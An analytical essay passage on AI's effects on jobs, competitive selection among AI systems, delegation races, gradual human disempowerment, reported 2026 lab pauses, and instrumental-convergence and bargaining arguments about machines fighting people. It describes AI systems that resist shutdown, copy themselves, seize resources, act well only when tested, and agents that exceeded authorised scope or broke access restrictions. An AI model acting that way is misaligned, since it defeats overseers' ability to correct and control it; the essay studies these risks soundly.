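Imas expects the relational sector to grow as people become richer. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, he argues, people will spend more of their income on things whose value depends on a person. Rich households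 already spend more this way. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on them. Trammell thinks this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy. A medieval lord with more money might have hired another musician, but someone with the same money today can buy recordings, games and flights. AI would speed up this kind of invention, so the habits of today's billionaires, which Imas takes as a guide, may reveal little about what people will want when there is much more to buy.

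Trammell's objection is convincing as a warning about the long run, since Imas's household figures compare people who can all buy the same products. The objection is weaker for care and teaching, which still employ many people after two centuries of invention. Imas estimates that the more relational parts of the American economy employ nearly 50 million people, but many of them have their jobs partly because no machine can yet do the work.

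The two men disagree less than it first appears, because Imas accepts that the labour share may fall. The outcome for workers depends on how far it falls and how evenly they divide what remains. Suppose 100 workers earn 60 of the 100 units of income in an economy, or 0.6 each. Machines then raise total income to 1,000 and do everything except the work that buyers want from people. If buyers spend a tenth of their income on such work, and all of that goes to wages, workers earn 100 units, or 1 each. If buyers spend only a fiftieth, workers earn 0.2 each, a third of their old wage.

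Most workers could be worse off even with the better of these averages. If five stars took 60 of the 100 units, the other 95 workers would earn about 0.42 each, less than before. This is a danger in sport and music, because one broadcast or recording can reach millions of people, who mostly want to see the best. The exclusivity in Imas's experiments has a similar limit, since owning something sets a buyer apart only if other people want it and can't have it.

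Care spreads income more widely, because a nurse can look after only a few patients at once. But people who had lost office jobs would look for work in care too, and the extra applicants would hold down pay. If most income went to the owners of machines, everyone else's earnings would also depend heavily on how many tutors, cooks and singers those owners wanted to hire. Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries, and he worries more about poorer countries that live by producing commodities for them.

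### The employment record so far

Most employers care about the cost and quality of work, not who did it. Their hiring is weak evidence of whether people prefer human-made goods, but it shows what happens to workers whose buyers don't have that preference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of one online freelancing platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. But researchers in Denmark and the United States found no clear relationship between AI and total national employment.

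The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier.

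Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment of young workers held up where people use it more as an assistant. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

The comparison can't establish what causes the difference between occupations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs that employ graduates, who may have faced other problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. It's unclear which figure is better, because if AI is good at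 what formal education teaches, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in that sample but only 2 points in a large national survey, and a 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

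### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that this overlap has misled researchers about AI's effect on junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners over video calls, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and suitability for remote work separately, each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

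The timing also favours their explanation. The economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. According to Employ America, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, when recent graduates had already been losing ground to other workers for years. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026).

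But Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to their own payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted the decline. They suspect that the data sets differ, and when two causes affect nearly the same occupations, modest differences in the data can change which one appears responsible. Lambert and Schindler simulated errors in their measures, though, and concluded that only implausibly large ones could make an effect of AI look like an effect of remote work. But their data stop in 2025, and they don't claim that AI has had no effect on the labour market. The gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026, long after most firms had settled their remote-work arrangements, which is easier to explain if AI is part of the cause.

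The two explanations may overlap. Deming suggests in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter *Forked Lightning*, that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks that machines could read. A firm that already sends written instructions to a remote junior employee and gets back a finished file can easily send the same instructions to an AI.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked instead at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of American graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. They found some sign that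 unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

This design can detect a sudden setback for graduates in particular, but it would miss one that hit the comparison groups equally hard. It also misses a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café, because she isn't unemployed. Her absence from programming still adds to the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, so both studies could be right.

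### Other countries and what employers report

Results from other countries are just as mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). But total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but that total employment did not clearly differ at firms using AI intensively.

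Canada shows almost the reverse pattern. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate harm to young workers across the 27 member states up to 2025, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Eurofound classified occupations by how much their workers actually use AI, which is better evidence than estimates of what AI could do in theory. But it mainly studied people aged 15 to 29, so the average could hide a setback for those just starting out.

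Employers' own reports suggest that AI has rarely led directly to job cuts. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* describes an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Of those using AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Only 9% of the employers that made cuts named AI as the main reason, which is about 1% of all the employers using AI. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so the survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs. It could also miss much of the harm to beginners, since a firm that leaves a junior post unfilled may not consider this a cut. Among employers that linked cuts to AI, 47% said early-career workers had suffered more than experienced ones, and 9% said the opposite.

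On this evidence, AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026, but it had probably made it somewhat harder to start an office career, though nobody can say by how much. Most of the data come from when AI systems were much weaker. If experience protects older workers, that protection may not last. Clemens Fuest, who heads the German institute behind the 14% figure, warns that young people whom firms don't hire will never gain that experience, and that Europe could end up with both unemployment and a shortage of skilled workers.

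## Whether competition among people hands the advantage to machines

An employer who would like to train a beginner may still give the work to an AI, because a competitor that uses AI can charge less. Neither firm wants machines to replace people. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that such choices will nevertheless produce AI systems that act against people's interests. Butler had likewise expected people to develop their own successors because doing so suited them.

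### Selection by firms and armies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks calls these variation, retention and differential fitness. None of them requires genes, so even web browsers can meet all three. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

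Firms and armies select among AI systems by adopting the ones that get results, and developers copy or build on those systems and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects the less scrupulous systems to do better. A system told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so it does worse whenever a crime would help and nobody would notice. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off will probably stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

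Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how fast a trait spreads. If copies match their originals exactly, it reduces to

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with the copying rate ÷ average copying rate

where the covariance measures how closely the trait and the copying rate go together. Imagine that half of all AI systems ask a person before they spend money and half don't. If the number of cautious systems grows by 10% a year and the number of incautious ones by 30%, the covariance is 0.05 and the average copying rate is 1.2. The incautious share therefore rises by about four percentage points in the first year, from 50% to 54%. After ten years it is 84%, though nobody chose that figure.

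If the two growth rates were swapped, the cautious systems would have 84% instead. Lewontin's conditions are enough for selection, but which traits it favours depends on what buyers reward.

### Whether selection favours selfish machines

AI clearly meets two of the conditions. Developers reuse code, data and designs, so new models resemble old ones, and some models have far more users than others. Variation is less certain. Hendrycks expects many kinds of AI because an army and an advertising agency want different things, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and millions of people use copies of each. If one company dominated, which Hendrycks thinks highly improbable, its staff's intentions would shape most of the world's AI. That would weaken selection but create the concentrated power that Kokotajlo fears.

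The claim that selection will make AIs selfish is more doubtful. An owner will replace an AI that they catch deceiving them, but may highly value one that deceives their rivals or a regulator. Competition should therefore favour systems that are loyal to whoever pays for them and indifferent to everyone else. This is a good reason to fear what owners will do with machines, but a weaker reason to fear that machines will turn on their owners.

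Hendrycks would reply that owners can reward only what they can see. Volkswagen sold cars that kept their emissions low during official tests and polluted more afterwards, and an AI that could recognise a test might likewise behave well only while being tested. If so, selection would favour systems that seem loyal, including some that aren't.

He also uses "selfish" very broadly. On his definition, an AI that puts someone out of work by taking over her job has often behaved selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word to AIs that help people to develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. By this standard, a word processor that put three typists out of work was also selfish. Competition will almost certainly favour machines that are selfish in this broad sense, but a catastrophe is likely only if they are selfish in a narrower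 sense, such as resisting people's attempts to correct them.

### Breeding for docility

People have directed the evolution of other species for thousands of years. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only the tamest in each generation, and within a few decades his institute had foxes that wagged their tails and sought out human company. Since people decide which AI systems to train, sell and switch off, perhaps they can select those for docility too.

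Hendrycks answers that a system that understands its situation can hide the traits its developers are trying to remove. A developer who removes a profitable trait may also lose customers to one who keeps it. And once people depend on a system, they can't easily withdraw it, just as nobody could now shut down the internet to rebuild it more securely. He also rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection in AI, because developers who choose whatever is most competitive are only passing on the pressure they are under.

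He is wrong to reject it, because competitive pressure can favour docility. Dog breeders compete for customers too, and few families want a dog that bites. But when Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, he had two advantages that AI developers lack. No rival was making money from fierce foxes, and the foxes didn't know what he was measuring.

Breeding should therefore work best against faults that tests reveal and customers dislike. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had such a fault. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company abandoned a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI selected against disobedience while rivals were close behind it. *AI #196*, a newsletter by the commentator thezvi, reports that OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by late November. If Astra 6.2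 passed the tests that its predecessor failed, that would be good evidence that it was more obedient, but a model that had only learned to recognise the tests would pass them too.

### Competing for the same resource

Even if machines multiply much faster than people, people need not die out. In ecology, the principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species can't coexist indefinitely in a stable environment if the same resource limits both. The species that can manage on less of it displaces the other. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated this with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. When he grew two species on the same food, one died out. But when he grew the losing species with a third one, which fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

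Sharing a resource is harmless while there is plenty of it, as when people and whales breathe the same air. People need food, water and shelter, while machines need chips, electricity and cooling, so their needs overlap mainly in land, water and energy. Land and energy could limit both people and machines once chips became cheap, as in Barnett's model of wages.

Having different diets isn't much protection, however. People don't eat what gorillas eat, but they clear the forests where gorillas live. Hendrycks expects people to end up in a similar position once they have nothing that machines need. He thinks cooperation based on returning favours will last only while each side has something to offer, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens.

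Unlike gorillas, people can own a forest or vote to protect it. Competitive exclusion depends on the most effective user of a resource getting it. A law that reserves farmland for food prevents this, however efficiently a data centre could use the same field. People are therefore safe from exclusion as long as they can make and enforce such laws.

### Losing share, livelihood or control

Losing ground to machines can mean several things, which a simple example helps to separate. Suppose AI-run firms produce 1% of an economy's output and grow by 20% a year, while human-run firms produce the other 99% and grow by 5%. The ratio of AI-run to human-run output starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.20/1.05 each year. The two are equal after

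ln 99 ÷ ln(1.20/1.05) ≈ 34 years.

The human-run firms grow throughout, but this assumes that the AI-run firms don't take anything the human-run firms need. The last column of the table shows what happens if a shared limit, such as the supply of electricity, holds the whole economy to 5% growth while the shares change in the same way.

| Year | Human-run share of output | Human-run output, no shared limit | Human-run output, whole economy limited to 5% growth |
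|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| 20 | 87% | 263 | 232 |
| 34 | 51% | 520 | 270 |
| 50 | 11% | 1,135 | 127 |
| 70 | 0.9% | 3,012 | 26 |

With or without the limit, human-run firms end up with less than 1% of the economy. Without it, they produce 30 times as much as they did at the start, and with it, about a quarter as much. A falling share therefore threatens livelihoods only if something stops total output from growing. Something probably would stop it over 70 years, because the version without a limit requires AI-run output to grow about 350,000-fold.

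Neither version determines who is in control. An AI may run a firm that belongs to a pension fund, and the fund's members keep their votes even if human managers run little of the economy. But firms also spend money on lobbying and advertising. By year 50, with or without the limit, AI-run firms would have eight times the output of human-run ones and could outspend them in any argument about the law. People could lose political influence this way while their incomes were still rising.

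### The race to delegate

Hendrycks describes a hypothetical war in which leaders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that they are certain to lose the war if the enemy does this and they don't. He thinks rational leaders might take the risk.

This can be written as a game between two states. Victory is worth 100 points and defeat 0, and evenly matched states expect 50 each. A state that delegates alone wins unless it loses control of its weapons. If both delegate and the risks are independent, the chance that neither loses control is 81%. For now, losing control counts as 0 for both sides, the same as defeat. State A's points are listed first.

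| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| **A delegates** | 90, 0 | 40.5, 40.5 |

A gets more by delegating whether B holds back (90 instead of 50) or also delegates (40.5 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 40.5 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

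The result depends on the assumption that losing control is no worse than losing the war. Suppose instead that losing control is a disaster for both states, L points worse than defeat. Delegating alone is then worth 90 − 0.1L, which is less than 50 if L is above 400. If the enemy has already delegated, delegating is worth 40.5 − 0.19L and holding back is worth −0.1L, so holding back is better if L is above 450. A state should therefore hold back whatever its enemy does if the gap between defeat and disaster is more than four and a half times the gap between victory and defeat. Leaders who thought that losing control could mean human extinction would presumably put L far above 450.

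They might still delegate if they underestimated the risk. If they believed it was 1% instead of 10%, they would hold back regardless of what the enemy did only if L exceeded 4,950. Better evidence about the danger could therefore prevent a race even between states that don't trust each other.

A promise does not help in the original game, because breaking it raises a state's payoff from 50 to 90. Inspection can help if it catches a cheat in time for the other state to delegate as well, since the cheat then gets only 40.5. Each state then does better by keeping its promise if the chance of detection is above 81%. If sanctions take another 40 points from a caught cheat, a 45% chance is enough. But if L is between 400 and 450, each state wants to hold back as long as the other does, so a believable promise would be enough by itself.

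States may find it easier to agree on limits to training AI models than on keeping people in charge of weapons, because limits on training are much easier to verify. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. A drone looks the same whether or not a person approves each shot, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

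The game between companies is usually less harsh, because a firm can survive in second place. If a company that held back while its rival delegated got 45 points instead of 0, it would do better than if it also delegated, which would earn it only 40.5. One company might race ahead, but the other would have no reason to follow. Companies can also take risks for reasons other than competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics, because some companies accept known dangers for profit. An indifferent company has an incentive to claim that competition forced it to take those risks.

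### Gradual disempowerment

People could also hand over control without a war, or even without deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI. People influence governments and economies by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence depends more on these institutions needing human work to function. That need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

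Wages give people money to spend, and what they buy determines what firms produce. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If labour's share of income fell towards zero, as in Restrepo's model, workers' purchases would have much less influence on what firms produce. Firms would also let AI make more of their decisions, because firms that insisted on human approval would be slower. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for machines, and that people are reluctant to spend years training for work a machine may soon do. Fewer people would then have the skills to take the work back.

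The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing armies. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often listen to them less, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and human officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated police would not refuse.

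The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing to spread. Until now an idea has needed human minds to carry it, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation without followers. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, those posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern had spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

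Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another shifts the burden to the second. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment resembles the growth example without a shared limit, and absolute disempowerment resembles the version with one.

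*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume AI advances without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable, because if millions of people lost their jobs, they could vote for limits on AI, strike or block the construction of data centres while machines still depended on human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance, but companies can't be sure of getting the result they want in every election.

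The comparison with oil states also supports a less gloomy conclusion. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, at least while it still needs them as workers and soldiers. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. However, they live among working people who expect to become pensioners themselves.

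Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that human work protects people's interests in ways that laws alone would not, but they have not shown that this protection would disappear before anyone could replace it. They propose measuring the loss, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Such measurements would give voters some warning.

Some people would hand control to AI on purpose. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi reports that many people who oppose giving the future to AI have also realised how strong the pressure to do so would be once superintelligence existed. He concludes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for avoiding this.

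### Who held back in 2026

If competition left companies no choice, none of the leading ones would have slowed down in 2026. One change early that year fits this prediction. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to reason.

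Yet Anthropic was also withholding a model at the time, holding back Mythos from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The quotation comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise very critical of the company.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. The ban on overtaking lets drivers slow down without losing their place. Siegler admitted that the comparison was imperfect,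 because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

In September Amodei called for something closer to such a rule in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to admit outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate and countries to cooperate. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to an ANI report, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

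The American government did not supply the missing rule. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he refused to slow the industry down. In terms of the game, auditors might make cheating easier to catch, but the accord added no legal penalty for it.

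On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that over 100 more employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

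Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can confirm the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when the model is safe enough to train. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the company is unlikely to have invented the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. It postponed a future model, so its current sales did not suffer.

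The delay did not obviously hurt the company with investors either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Anthropic's rivals did not stop. OpenAI had just released its new models, and Google's Gemini Neon was also new. But a few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. OpenAI also published figures on how well its models predict text and suggested using this measure to pace development. A shared measure could make an agreement easier to check, if outsiders could verify the figures.

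Amodei thinks that competition between companies can encourage safety. He asks applicants who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which often become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to go faster. Both effects are plausible. The recruitment example shows that firms sometimes select for caution, contrary to Hendrycks's expectation, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the acceleration is real.

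In 2026, companies held back for weeks or months, sometimes without any promise that others would do the same, which refutes the claim that nobody can hold back. The weaker claim that no company will hold back long enough to lose its place among the leaders could still be true, since none of these pauses tested it. Amodei himself calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

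Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American company wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would stop American companies from gaining an advantage when their American rivals wait, but it would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and the law would require a new wait for each generation of models. Lasting restraint would therefore probably need an agreement with China that both countries could verify.

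## Whether capable machines would have reason to fight people

Rivalry among people could lead them to lose control even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. A conflict between people and machines, however, would require a machine to try to disable people, coerce them or take what they hold. Software did not evolve by fighting for food or mates, so anyone who expects it to start a fight has to explain where the motive would come from.

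### The chess-playing robot

The usual explanation is that almost any goal could give a machine a motive to fight people. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless their designers took care to prevent it. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behavior Omohundro compares to that of "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

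Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means because those means help with nearly any goal. They include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Even a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers. It might have reason to fight people because they might try to stop it, and because their bodies and belongings are made of matter it could use.

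To get from this thesis to a conflict, the argument needs four premises:

1. The machine has lasting goals.
2. Pursuing resources and continued operation would serve those goals.
3. People hold the resources and can switch the machine off.
4. Taking what people hold is cheaper for the machine than sharing it with them.

### Machines that want little or nothing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why an intelligent system should have desires at all. Most technology does its job without wanting anything, and software might write emails or direct air traffic the same way. A program that translates one sentence at a time has no later goal that seizing a data centre would serve.

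People could probably get a lot of use out of such systems, but companies are also building agents that work unsupervised for days. An agent that plans for a week has something like a week-long goal, even if "desire" is the wrong word for it. Such a goal is enough for Omohundro's argument if it lasts long enough for the agent to do damage, because he counts as intelligent any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve some goal.

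A machine might also have a goal that is easy to satisfy. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might check again, and then build better instruments to keep checking. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the machine loses nothing by using more resources and has no other goal to pursue, it never has a reason to stop.

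A machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips would stop early if it needed to be only 99% sure it had made them, or if it also aimed to limit its effort. Limited goals are a real safeguard if designers can instil them. But training gives designers only indirect control over what a system ends up pursuing, and a customer who pays for an agent may prefer one that doesn't give up.

### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

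Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a robot that wanted to bring someone milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to accumulate wealth.

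To find out what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with desires drawn at random. Each possible outcome is scored independently of the others. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone.

Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions. She tends to favour actions with more predictable results, actions that preserve her current desires, and actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80% chance that the first is not, in which case she will wait.

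Gallow uses an example to distinguish a bias towards having later choices from a desire for power, which it may resemble. Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she gets the same choice again. Nearly all the later choices come after playing, so the bias makes her more likely to play and can lead her to risk her life.

The bias towards preserving desires most closely matches Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, and it matters because people might want to switch a machine off to change its goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

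Gallow makes a good case against the claim that nearly every conceivable goal would lead a machine to fight. But nobody will build a machine with random goals like Sia's. Companies train AI systems to make money, find proofs and finish long projects, and more computing power and time usually help with these. Gallow grants that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than some random alternative. The danger therefore depends on what training produces, and he concludes that finding out will take experiments rather than armchair reasoning.

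### Making machines that would not want to fight

People currently control the resources and can switch machines off. This gives a machine a reason to fight them only if they would use that power to frustrate its goals. Successful alignment would remove that reason, because a machine that wanted what people wanted would not want to stop them from switching it off, even if it could lose something as a result.

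The argument from instrumental convergence allows for exceptions. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's definition of drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He thinks designers might be able to build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, but that it would probably be easier to build one that valued only the digits of pi.

Bostrom warns against relying on a machine's own interests to keep it cooperative. A machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might help people for years because they supplied its electricity. If it came to expect that destroying them would let it calculate more digits, it would turn on them at once, with no change in its goal. Its years of help would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed people.

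### Why fighting is wasteful

Even a machine with hostile goals might prefer a deal. Wars destroy things, so two sides that could foresee how a war would end could both gain by agreeing to a similar division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) made this the central puzzle about war. He argued that an explanation of war must show why the two sides cannot find an agreement that both prefer, as well as showing that each expects to gain from fighting.

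Suppose that people and machines dispute a stock of resources worth 1 in total. The machines would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the machines and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to people. Any split that gives the machines between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both sides better off than war. In general, if the machines win with probability p, the acceptable splits give them a share between

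p − (machines' cost of fighting) and p + (people's cost of fighting).

However strong the machines are, there are settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, as long as fighting causes any losses. So superiority does not make war rational, even between parties who care nothing for each other.

The machines' advantage does make the peace worse for people. If the machines had a 99% chance of winning a war, and fighting it would lose them the equivalent of only 1% of the resources at stake, they would accept no less than 98% of those resources. People would keep at most 2%, and fear of war might push them to accept less. Their position would resemble that of the domesticated humans Butler pictured, but without any assurance of being well fed.

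The calculation also assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. An off switch seems hard to divide, since either people can use it or they can't. Fearon doubts that such disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. People might keep the right to shut a machine down, but only for stated reasons or after a review.

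### Hidden strength

A bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the machines know they would win with probability 0.8, while people believe the probability is 0.5. With the same costs as before, the machines hold out for at least 0.7, but people offer no more than 0.6.

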